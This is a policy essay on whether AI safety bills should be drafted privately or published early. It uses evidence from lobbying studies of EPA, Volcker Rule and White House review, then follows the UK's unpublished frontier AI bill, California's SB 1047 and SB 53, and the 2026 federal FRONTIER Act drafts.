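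OSHA's record also suggests that comments are most likely to improve clauses on practical matters, such as scaffolding. In AI rules, these include deadlines for reporting incidents and methods of protecting model weights, and companies can usefully explain what works. Judging how dangerous a capability is resembles judging how toxic a chemical is. OSHA could stand firm on toxicity because it had its own scientists and consultants. CAISI would need its own experts too, or it would have to rely on the developers' judgment.

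The evidence is much thinner for bills, because none of these studies looked at comments on draft legislation. A bill's sponsor, unlike an agency, has no duty to answer comments. Submitting very long comments should therefore be a less effective tactic than it is with an agency, because the sponsor can leave a 200-page filing unopened. But the sponsor can just as easily ignore a two-page letter from an academic who has found a real mistake, so commenters who have nothing else to offer lose the protection they would have with an agency.

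Mass campaigns may work better on bills than on rules. *Policy Influence* found that public pressure reached agencies mainly through members of Congress. With a bill, those members make the decision themselves. They are free to count letters, and they have more reason than agency staff to care how many voters sent them. A campaign is better suited to getting a clause kept or removed than to getting it corrected, since a form letter has little room to explain what is wrong with a definition.

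Sponsors could partly make up for what bills lack by publishing the comments they receive and a short reason for each important change. Outsiders could then check who asked for what and who got it, as researchers do with agencies. This would be a lot of work for a congressional office with a handful of policy staff, and some of the reasons would be embarrassing.

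## Whether private drafting keeps lobbyists out

The case for drafting in private assumes that opponents can't organize against wording they haven't seen. Some congressional negotiators have found this to be true. For example, staff credited secrecy with keeping lobbyists' additions out of the 2015 Medicare law. But private drafting protects a rule from AI developers only if they haven't read the draft. Most evidence on who deals with rule-writers before a text is public comes from federal agencies, because some of them log their outside contacts and congressional offices don't have to.

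### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) covers 90 rules, nearly all the standards the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from large industrial sources. Each rule applied to one kind of industry, such as coke ovens or boat manufacturing. The EPA doesn't have to record its outside contacts until it publishes a proposal, but for these rules it had logged many earlier contacts too. Law students noted from the logs who had been in touch with the agency, when and how.

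Before publishing a proposal, the EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outside groups on each rule. Industry accounted for 84 informal contacts, such as meetings, calls and letters, and for another 86 written exchanges that began when the EPA formally asked companies for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule. Public interest groups averaged 0.7, so on many rules they can have had none at all. By these averages, industry had 120 informal contacts for every one by a public interest group. (The article puts the ratio at 170 or more, which doesn't match its own figures.)

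The gap was much smaller once the proposals were public, when industry filed about 15 comments for every one from a public interest group. The comparison is rough, since a phone call takes less work than a comment, but it suggests that industry's advantage was greatest while the text was private.

The companies' gains from those early contacts are harder to measure. The EPA made about 13 significant changes to each rule after publishing it, and 83% of them weakened the rule. But Wagner and colleagues could not measure changes before publication, because companies often got involved before the EPA had written a first draft. The companies may already have won a lot by the time a rule was published, or the EPA may have proposed strict rules because it expected to have to weaken them. The 83% is approximate, since the students classifying the changes sometimes disagreed.

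The EPA had good reason to talk to the companies, because the law required it to base each limit on the best-performing plants in an industry and the companies had the data on how those plants worked. One EPA official told the researcher Cary Coglianese that without industry's help the agency would be looking at textbooks and "writing rules that are ridiculous." A corporate official told Coglianese about spending nine months on a 300-page document, with a draft regulation and technical data, which the company gave the EPA before the agency had really started work. The official said it had "a tremendous impact."

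Public interest groups had little say in the contents of these rules, but they did influence when the EPA issued them. The agency issued 66 of the 90 under court-ordered deadlines, after lawsuits that Wagner and colleagues believe came mostly or entirely from such groups. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the deadlines also made the EPA more dependent on companies for information, since it had less time to find it elsewhere. A law that gave CAISI a year to write audit rules for frontier AI could have the same effect.

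### The banks and the Volcker Rule

The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investment in hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress left many of its terms for regulators to define. Five federal bodies, including the Federal Reserve and the SEC, voluntarily published logs of their meetings about Dodd-Frank. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, Krawiec used the logs to see who met with these bodies between July 2010, when the president signed the act, and October 2011, when the agencies proposed the rule.

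Financial companies, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for 418 of the 449 meetings she counted, or 93%. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, while unions, public interest groups and researchers together had 19. The remaining 12 were with Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who devised the rule, the two senators who sponsored it, or their staffs.

These figures overstate the number of separate meetings, because Krawiec counted a group meeting once for each organization that attended. One SEC meeting in April 2011 included 27 representatives of financial institutions. The method also inflates the total for unions and advocacy groups, since four of their five meetings with the SEC were a single meeting with four unions. The 93% is best read as industry's share of attendance. It also doesn't reflect the quality of access. The head of Goldman Sachs, for example, once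 met the SEC's chair with no other outsiders present.

The public could also take part during the same period. A council of regulators asked for comments before studying the rule and received about 8,000 letters, 91% of them copies of one form letter. Few of the other letters from individuals addressed the definitions that the banks were discussing in person.

Krawiec's most useful finding for AI is that companies with competing interests did little to check each other. Hedge funds mostly asked regulators to protect their own business, including the money that banks invested in them. Krawiec had thought they might support limits on trading by banks, which competed with them. Large investors such as pension funds, which the rule's sponsors had expected to benefit, hardly took part. Rival AI developers might likewise spend their private meetings asking for exemptions, even if they correct each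 other in public comments.

Publishing the logs let outsiders see how uneven access was, but did not even it out. This suggests that Murphy's proposal to disclose early contacts might not even out access either, because it would inform public interest groups but would not pay for anyone to attend a meeting. Banks also kept asking for meetings after the proposed rule was public. Sunlight Foundation's *Who met most with regulators to try to shape the Volcker Rule* (2013) counted meetings with three agencies up to December 2013, two years after the proposal. Fourteen of the 20 most active organizations were financial institutions, and four more were their trade association or law firms that represented them. The leading reform group, Americans for Financial Reform, had attended only 12 meetings.

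Meeting counts measure attempts to influence a rule, as Krawiec acknowledges. Libgober's study of share prices is still the best evidence that such attempts succeeded.

### A second private stage

Drafting of a federal rule usually becomes private again after the comment period. The agency revises its text and, if the rule is significant, sends it to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Outsiders can ask to meet the office's staff during the review.

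Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined 1,526 final rules that went through this review between January 2005 and June 2011. Interest groups had lobbied the office on 126 of them. For those rules, the researchers used text-matching software to compare what the agency had submitted with what it later published. On average, 18% of the text had changed. The median was 11%, although a few rules changed almost completely.

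Rules changed more when more groups lobbied. Each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of change. The estimate for meetings attended only by public interest groups was larger, at about 5 points, but these meetings were so rare that the result could easily be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that public interest groups achieve less than industry when they meet the office alone.

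The software could not tell whether a rule had become stricter or looser, and Haeder and Yackee say that the link between lobbying and change may not be causal, since a controversial rule might attract both lobbyists and White House edits. Still, their two examples suggest that lobbying had an effect. After drug companies lobbied, a rule gained an extra year before it took effect for a widely used asthma drug. In the other case, a union of administrative law judges met with the office about a rule whose mandatory program would have taken scheduling away from its members, and the program became a three-year pilot. So this stage can help groups other than businesses.

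The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) meets anyone who asks and has had to log its meetings since 1993. Even so, industry groups and law and lobbying firms made up almost two-thirds of the attendance at nearly 800 meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), in which Haeder and Yackee discuss their research. To attend, a group has to know that a review is under way and have somebody free to go.

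| Stage | What researchers counted | Industry and its representatives | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA air rules, before the proposal | Informal contacts per rule | 84 | Public interest groups 0.7, states 9 |
| EPA air rules, comment period | Comments per rule | 35 | Public interest groups 2.4 |
| Volcker Rule, before the proposal | Meetings, counted once per organization | 418 | 31 |
| White House review | Share of attendance | Almost two-thirds | Just over one-third |

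### Private from whom?

In all of these cases, officials discussed the draft with the companies it would bind while the public could not read it. The argument that private drafting gives opponents nothing to attack depends on keeping the text from those companies too. Keeping it only from the public may be the worst arrangement for a strict rule, because the companies can still press for changes and the groups that would oppose those changes don't know what they are.

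The agencies in these studies weren't trying to keep companies out, and the EPA's training materials encouraged staff to consult them. So the studies show who takes part when officials allow it, but they don't prove that a determined sponsor in Congress would fail to keep companies out. A congressional office also depends less on companies for data when its bill sets broad duties and leaves the technical details to an agency.

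Known cases suggest that AI developers usually have access to private drafting. A lobbyist took part in the talks on the unpublished Senate bill, a few technology companies saw details of the White House framework, and Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. The drafters of the EU's code of practice also held separate workshops for model developers.

But these are individual episodes, and nobody can yet calculate the AI industry's share of contacts as Krawiec did for the banks. Federal lobbying reports list what a company spent, the bills it lobbied on, and the chambers or agencies it contacted, but not the officials it met or the drafts it saw. A company could report lobbying on "AI legislation" whether it had read a confidential draft or only sent a letter about a published one.

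### The British bill that never appeared

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won, but more than two years later the government had not published a draft frontier AI bill.

Ministers have left open the possibility of a bill without settling what it would do. In September 2026, a spokesperson warned against assuming that current law would be enough for more capable AI (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The following month, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

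On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Constantin also reported his warning that a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (*Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

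Keeping the text private did not protect the bill from the objection that it would drive AI companies away from Britain. Opponents can raise that objection to almost any national law, however it is worded. A published draft would at least have let people examine it, because supporters could have pointed to a particular duty and asked which company would leave over it. A developer might well withhold a model from Britain to avoid a licensing system, but it is much less likely to do so over a duty to send a regulator a safety framework that it already publishes in California.

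Publication might not have saved the bill, because a government that can't agree on its aims may have nothing coherent to publish. There is no good public evidence on whether AI companies talked ministers out of legislating. British departments publicly list ministers' meetings with outside organizations, but the entries usually give only a few words about the subject.

The government did put one related power in writing in October, when it proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A power to test is narrower than a duty to submit every advanced model for testing, so Reynolds could consistently support the power and oppose the duty. Adding a clause to a bill already before Parliament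 gives opponents less time to organize than a draft bill would, but it also leaves less time for anyone to notice if the discretion is too broad or a definition is wrong.

### Choosing the readers

Supporters of private drafting can reply that a sponsor, unlike an agency that habitually calls the industry first, can leave developers out and show the draft to academics, former employees of AI companies, independent testers and a few advocacy groups. This would provide the privacy their argument requires, and the agency studies don't rule it out.

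She would lose information, though. Outsiders can tell her that a whistleblower clause has a gap, but they may not know how long a developer needs to investigate an incident or which security measures would stop its engineers from working. A rule based on the best current practice, like the EPA's air standards, would be especially hard to write without the companies' help. Former employees can provide some of this information, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say.

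A sponsor who shuts developers out also has to guess which duties they could accept. According to the EPA's training materials, early contact "builds support for the Agency's decisions," and a company that has helped write a clause will find it awkward to attack it later. Developers will read the bill anyway once she introduces it, and they can then tell undecided legislators that nobody consulted them.

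A sponsor can reduce these losses by asking developers for facts without showing them the text. About half of the EPA's early contacts with industry grew out of formal requests for information. Individual members of Congress can't compel answers, although a committee can issue a subpoena. Answers that nobody else can check will also favor the companies, so the sponsor needs an expert who can tell when a developer is exaggerating a cost.

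Leaks limit how long she can keep developers out. Suppose each reader independently has a 3% chance of leaking the draft (an invented figure). With ten readers, the draft has a 74% chance of staying private (0.97^10). With thirty, the chance falls to 40%. A large developer with lobbyists in Washington will probably be among the first to get a leaked copy, while a small nonprofit may not hear of it until a newspaper publishes it.

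If the sponsor asks the developers for advice on the wording itself, she gives up most of the protection that privacy offered against them. Keeping the draft from everyone else would still exclude startups and open-source developers without lobbyists, who can be damaging opponents. But it would also exclude the advocacy groups and academics most likely to object if the developers persuaded her to weaken a clause. Showing those groups the same text on the same day would let them answer the developers while she could still change her mind.

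## Whether early publication created the opposition: California, 2023 to 2025

California's SB 1047 is the best-documented case for testing whether early publication creates opposition. Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced the bill five months later. The legislature passed it after ten rounds of amendment, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 a year later. Committee analyses, lobbying letters and vote counts show who objected to which clause, when, and whether they stopped once it changed.

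### From outline to veto

As Senator Scott Wiener's office described the outline, companies would have disclosed how they tested their most advanced models for danger. "A reviewing body" would have assessed the disclosures, and companies that failed to take precautions would have faced "strong liability." The outline also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers.

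SB 1047, introduced on February 7, 2024, supplied the details. Before training a covered model, a developer would have to determine whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities," such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it would certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If it could not, it could still train the model with safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, but could not release it if it still posed an unreasonable risk.

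The bill met almost no resistance from legislators until the summer, according to the vote history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

| Vote in 2024 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee, April 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Senate Governmental Organization Committee, April 23 | 11 | 0 |
| Senate Appropriations Committee, May 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Full Senate, May 21 | 32 | 1 |
| Assembly Privacy Committee, June 18 | 8 | 0 |
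| Assembly Judiciary Committee, July 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee, August 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Full Assembly, August 28 | 48 | 16 |
| Full Senate, on the Assembly's version, August 29 | 30 | 9 |

The full Senate's two votes on the bill are the most useful comparison. Votes against it rose from one to nine in a little over three months, even though the legislature had by then softened or removed several of the clauses that opponents disliked most. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

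### When the opponents appeared

There is little sign of organized opposition during the outline's five months in public. The comments in Wiener's press release were friendly, but his office chose them. The surge of online criticism that Wiener answered in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* did not come until the spring of 2024. The quiet before February is weak evidence that the outline had few opponents, because no committee was yet collecting letters for or against the proposal, and lobbyists had little reason to spend money on stopping an outline that could not advance.

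The bill's full text drew a detailed attack the week Wiener introduced it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, examined its definitions in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* and concluded that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models." Organized groups were slower to oppose it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the April 2 hearing, lists nine opponents, all business or trade associations, and 41 supporters.

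By June 18, four weeks after the Senate passed the bill, 19 groups opposed it and two more would oppose it unless it changed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Some of the newcomers, such as the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Land Title Association, had no obvious connection to AI. They probably joined because business groups in Sacramento often sign each other's letters.

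The best-known opponents came later still. By mid-July, according to Fortune (2024), the critics included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator, and the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported in August on letters from Meta, Google and more than 130 startup founders. On August 15, eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom about their concerns. The former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also came out against the bill.

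Opposition therefore followed the bill's progress more closely than its publication. The campaign should have begun in the fall of 2023 if the outline had created it, or peaked in February or March if exact wording had been enough. Ball's article fits the second pattern, but most of the opposition grew as the bill came closer to becoming law. A company that expects most bills to die in committee can sensibly wait to see which ones survive.

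If Wiener had drafted in private until February, he would have avoided only five months of public exposure, during which little happened. California's legislature could not act on the printed bill until March 9, a month after its introduction, so opponents would still have had the spring and summer to organize. Supporters of private drafting can fairly reply that exposure during the spring and summer hurt the bill, and that a sponsor should add the contested text late in the session. But that is a reason not to leave any bill in public view for long, whether or not an outline came before it.

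The outline also failed to do what Wiener wanted. The provisions that caused the most trouble in 2024 included a test for models of similar capability, a penalty for perjury and a certificate that developers had to consider before training. His announcement of the outline mentioned none of them, so readers had no chance to correct them.

### Which models the bill covered

The February text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Another paragraph added models that fell below "the relevant threshold" on a benchmark but had "similar general capability." Ball pointed out that the text defined neither phrase. He also noted that open-source developers regularly match the performance of older, larger models with much smaller ones, so the benchmark test would cover startups that Wiener said he wanted to exempt.

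This was a mistake, and it took about four months to fix. The benchmark test was still in the bill when Wiener wrote his letter in May. The June 5 version dropped it and covered a new model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million, which excluded nearly every startup.

The fix gave opponents a different complaint. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (August 23, 2024), from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, criticized the bill for relying on "computing power and cost rather than capability," which would leave cheaper dangerous models unregulated. Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the supporters' side, quotes his warning that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," and says that nobody held this view. CalChamber had at least made the argument five weeks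 before the veto, though it is hard to believe that the group wanted small models regulated too.

A related dispute was over how much fine-tuning, or additional training of a finished model, should shift responsibility from the original developer to the person who modified the model. In early June the bill's threshold was a quarter of the computing power used to train the original. The Assembly privacy committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount used to train the smallest covered model.

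The committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. Its analysis cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many, could begin to change a model's behavior. The committee responded by letting the new agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

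By the final version, a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). CalChamber still objected that a developer could be liable for a model derived from its own "even if they had no role in building that other model." The objection had some force even after the change, because the original developer still had duties covering any modification that cost less than $10 million, and a cheap one might be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

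### Perjury and a catch-22

Ball wrote in February that whoever signed the safety certificate would be guilty of a felony if it turned out to be wrong. CalChamber raised the perjury clause in April and added that nobody could reach the certainty the certificate required (CalChamber 2024). Wiener answered in his May letter that perjury means intentionally lying to the government and that nobody is convicted of it for an honest mistake. He was right about the law, but the clause was removed in August anyway. The final bill instead required developers to send the attorney general a statement of compliance.

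Opponents did stop raising this objection. In its August alert, CalChamber acknowledged the change but said the amendments "fail to address the vast majority of the bill's core concerns." The clause had probably done little to make anyone safer, so Wiener lost little by dropping it, but he also gained little.

CalChamber had also argued that the certificate required developers to judge a model's safety before training it, when they could test the model only by training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis rejected this in April as a misreading, because a developer that could not certify its model could still go ahead with safeguards. Eleven weeks later the Assembly privacy committee quoted the same objection and largely accepted it. It thought that asking developers to assess a model "before it exists" was confusing.

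CalChamber, which opposed the bill, had found a genuine fault in it, but the committee corrected the fault by making the bill stricter, which can't have pleased CalChamber. The committee removed the certificate and the exemption that came with it, so every developer of a covered model had to write a safety plan and assess the risks.

### The Frontier Model Division

Ball predicted in February that the new agency's fees would amount to a tax on AI. In April, CalChamber complained of the agency's "ambiguous and ambitious purview." The Assembly privacy committee nevertheless gave the agency more power in June, allowing it to revise the thresholds and accredit auditors. The committee also put the agency under a five-member board, with seats for industry, academia and open-source developers, to guard against abuse.

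The decisive objection came from Anthropic, an AI developer. In a July letter headed "Support If Amended," it asked for a bill that punished companies for causing harm and gave officials less power to prescribe safety practices beforehand. The August amendments abolished the division and limited the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that some of the division's powers moved to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors.

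Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, as Fortune reported on August 26. The company still had concerns, including the surviving powers over audits (Anthropic, 2024). This is the clearest case in the dispute of a critic moving toward the bill after getting much of what it had asked for. CalChamber's alert of the same week no longer mentioned a new agency, but the group opposed the bill as strongly as before.

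### Liability for what other people do

The legal standard became easier to meet with each revision. In February a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to certify a model. In June its safety plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. By the end of August it had to take "reasonable care." Wiener had pointed out in May that California law already required everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure others.

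CalChamber's complaint hardly changed. In April it said that developers would be liable for failing to block "any conceivably harmful use of their models by others." In August it said they would be liable for "failing to guarantee against harmful uses," which overstates a duty of reasonable care. CalChamber also asked a better question, whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model without eliminating the chance that someone would use it to make a weapon. The usual legal answer is yes, since reasonable care does not require eliminating every risk, but nobody could say in advance how much risk a court would accept.

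Critics also kept objecting to the shutdown clause after it was amended. Open-source developers feared that they would have to build a "kill switch" into models that other people had already downloaded. In June the Assembly privacy committee limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled. Fei-Fei Li later wrote in Fortune that the kill switch would devastate open-source AI, a claim that Astral Codex Ten calls false. Pelosi and the eight members of Congress cited her article. This supports the claim that people keep judging a bill by a clause after its sponsors have changed it.

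Two of those eight, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, did read the new version. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" in a letter to the Assembly's speaker and singled out the new public reporting requirements (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They still opposed the bill, partly because they thought the methods for testing AI were too immature to support it and partly because they wanted Congress to regulate the subject. Wiener could not have met either objection by rewording the bill. CalChamber also said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it.

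Some specific complaints stopped once Wiener had dealt with them, as supporters of early publication would expect. But the remaining opponents included members of Congress, several of the largest AI companies and some of the state's most prominent investors.

### Corrections that industry had no reason to suggest

Public amendment also closed loopholes. The June 5 version exempted "derivative" models from most duties, and its definition of a derivative included an unmodified copy. A developer could have trained a dangerous model and released a copy without meeting those duties. Another clause required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which arguably meant they only had to try not to release it. The privacy committee's staff caught both problems and proposed new wording.

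Supporters of the bill also got a change they wanted. In April the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argued that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework" and suggested mandatory outside audits. The June amendments required audits from 2028, and the final bill required them every year from 2026. Overall, the bill lost an agency, a criminal penalty and the stricter liability standard, but it gained audits and some tighter definitions.

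### How SB 53 came about

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group's leaders included Li, one of SB 1047's most prominent critics. The group published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments, and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June. The report favored transparency, whistleblower protection, outside checks on developers' claims, and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse a particular bill.

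Wiener had meanwhile started again with a modest bill on CalCompute and whistleblowers, which the Senate passed 37 to 0. He added transparency duties in July, after the experts reported. An analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still used the older title, "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers." The Assembly amended the bill again on September 5. According to the California Legislature's (2025) summary, the amended bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It no longer included the audit duty added in July. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

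Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before its final passage, while trade groups including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association still opposed it. Both groups had opposed SB 1047 too.

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Plans for CalCompute | Yes | Yes |
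| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Duty of reasonable care against critical harm | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Yes | No |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |

The second bill kept four of the ten provisions. The six it dropped included every one that would have let somebody outside the company challenge its decision to release a model.

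SB 53's development was closer to staged disclosure than to early publication. The public debated principles in the spring, and the bill's main duties appeared in July, about two months before the legislature finished. SB 1047's main duties had been in print for more than six months by that stage. Both bills changed late. SB 1047's final amendments came six days before the Assembly vote, and an Assembly committee heard SB 53 six days after its September rewrite.

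### Why one bill became law

Early publication does not always stop a bill from passing the legislature, since SB 1047 passed both houses comfortably. But the two bills differed in content, timing, process and industry support, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. There is also no privately drafted version of SB 1047 to compare with the public one.

The simplest explanation is that SB 53 required less. In its alert, CalChamber had attacked liability for other people's misuse, identity checks on cloud customers, the kill switch and the vagueness of "reasonable care," and SB 53 contained none of these. This would also explain the Senate's unanimous vote, at least for the early version. It does not explain why SB 1047 failed, because a majority of legislators had been willing to pass that stricter bill.

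SB 1047 failed because Governor Newsom vetoed it. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. Newsom's stated objection, that the bill focused on the largest models, is only part of the explanation, since he later signed a bill that also regulates only the largest models. He may have worried more about heavy duties on developers than his veto message suggested, or he may have preferred a bill based on advice from his own experts.

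Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources suspected that wealthy technology donors had swayed the governor. These sources supported the bill and were explaining its defeat, and the article offers no direct evidence of what changed his mind. It cites a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%, so the veto was probably not a response to public opinion. If private access to the governor did decide the veto, publishing the bill later would not have removed that access.

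Industry support is harder to separate from the content of the bills. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified approval in August 2024 and endorsed SB 53 outright a year later, but SB 53 was also closer to what Anthropic had asked for. Companies' interests may also have shifted, because by 2025 some members of Congress were trying to preempt state AI laws altogether.

The last explanation is that Wiener learned from the first fight, and there is good evidence that he could have. In their letter opposing SB 1047, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they would support its whistleblower protections and CalCompute research, and they praised its public reporting. Those provisions make up most of SB 53. After the veto, Ball proposed breaking the bill into smaller pieces and suggested that the two sides might agree on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. SB 53 covered whistleblower protection and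 transparency but not audits.

Wiener could have heard some of this in private, as he had from the experts he consulted before the outline. But Lofgren, Eshoo and Ball were responding to published text, and Ball began within a week of its publication. If their reactions shaped SB 53, the time SB 1047 spent in public helped a later bill pass, though that bill lacked the audits, the shutdown duty and the power to stop a release.

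## A published draft and a leaked one: Congress in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, and asked for comments. On July 23, they introduced its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic gave its own draft frontier safety bill to a few congressional offices in confidence, but *Politico* obtained it and published it on October 16. The Obernolte-Trahan proposal and Anthropic's draft would both have outside evaluators check AI models and preempt some state laws.

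### The first two weeks

Critics attacked the preemption clause of the Great American AI Act on the day the draft appeared. The clause would stop states from requiring companies to test a model before releasing it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Semafor called preemption perhaps the most controversial provision.

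Haworth's group also had polls from both sponsors' districts. According to Gizmodo, it reported that 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk," and that 63% of Trahan's opposed efforts to weaken their own state's laws. Few people like the sound of weakening a safety law, so the polls are poor evidence of what constituents thought of the draft. They are better evidence of when the group began preparing, because a poll takes days to run and the group had almost certainly commissioned these before it could read the text. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, and his opponents had spent those months getting ready, so keeping the draft private for longer would not have stopped them.

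Opposition grew over the next two weeks. More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove preemption, and advocacy groups in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, wrote to her on June 17 to oppose the draft's approach, according to AI Brief's *Trahan faces backlash over federal AI regulation draft* (2026). Some critics were milder, including one quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* who said that the sponsors were taking the issue seriously but that states should continue to lead.

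Most of these critics wanted a clause removed and did not suggest other wording. Bullock was more useful to a drafter because he pointed out the gaps in the whistleblower and audit clauses and described a preemption clause he could accept. Under this "one-to-one" clause, federal rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting would displace only state frontier laws on those subjects.

### What changed in seven weeks

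The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)) has nine sections, compared with the draft's 45, and leaves out the provisions on education, jobs, cybersecurity and research. Trahan's office published summaries of both texts, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The comparison below follows them, except for the 72-hour deadline, which comes from the bill. "Stronger" means that the July bill requires more of developers or protects the public better.

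| Subject | June draft | July bill | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Stronger for most incidents |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model | Stronger |
| Size tiers | One upper tier, set by revenue | Two upper tiers, set by revenue and AI spending | Unclear |
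| Outside auditors | Licensed auditors for all large developers | Licensed auditors for the very largest, yearly compliance audits for all large ones | Unclear |
| Preemption | State laws targeting model development, for three years | State laws on three subjects, with no end date | Unclear |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal AI law | None | Weaker |
| Implementing office | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new under secretary, with no money authorized | Weaker |

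The emergency power is the largest addition. The secretary of commerce could stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so the secretary could stop a model for up to 135 days before needing a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

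The new size tiers help some developers and burden others. The June draft applied its heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The July bill applies them above $50 million, but only to developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Among companies that have trained a model large enough to be covered, one with $600 million in revenue that has spent $500 million on development would leave the upper tier, while one with $100 million in revenue that has spent $2 billion would enter it. A company with no revenue would stay out under both versions, however much it spent. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, praised the spending test for sparing startups, though none of the draft's critics described above had asked for it.

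The July bill partly closes the gap Bullock found in the audit clause. An auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then issue an emergency order. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes no requirement to fix inadequate safeguards when catastrophe is not imminent. The June draft required every large developer to have a licensed auditor judge whether its safeguards were adequate, but the July bill requires this only of the handful of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

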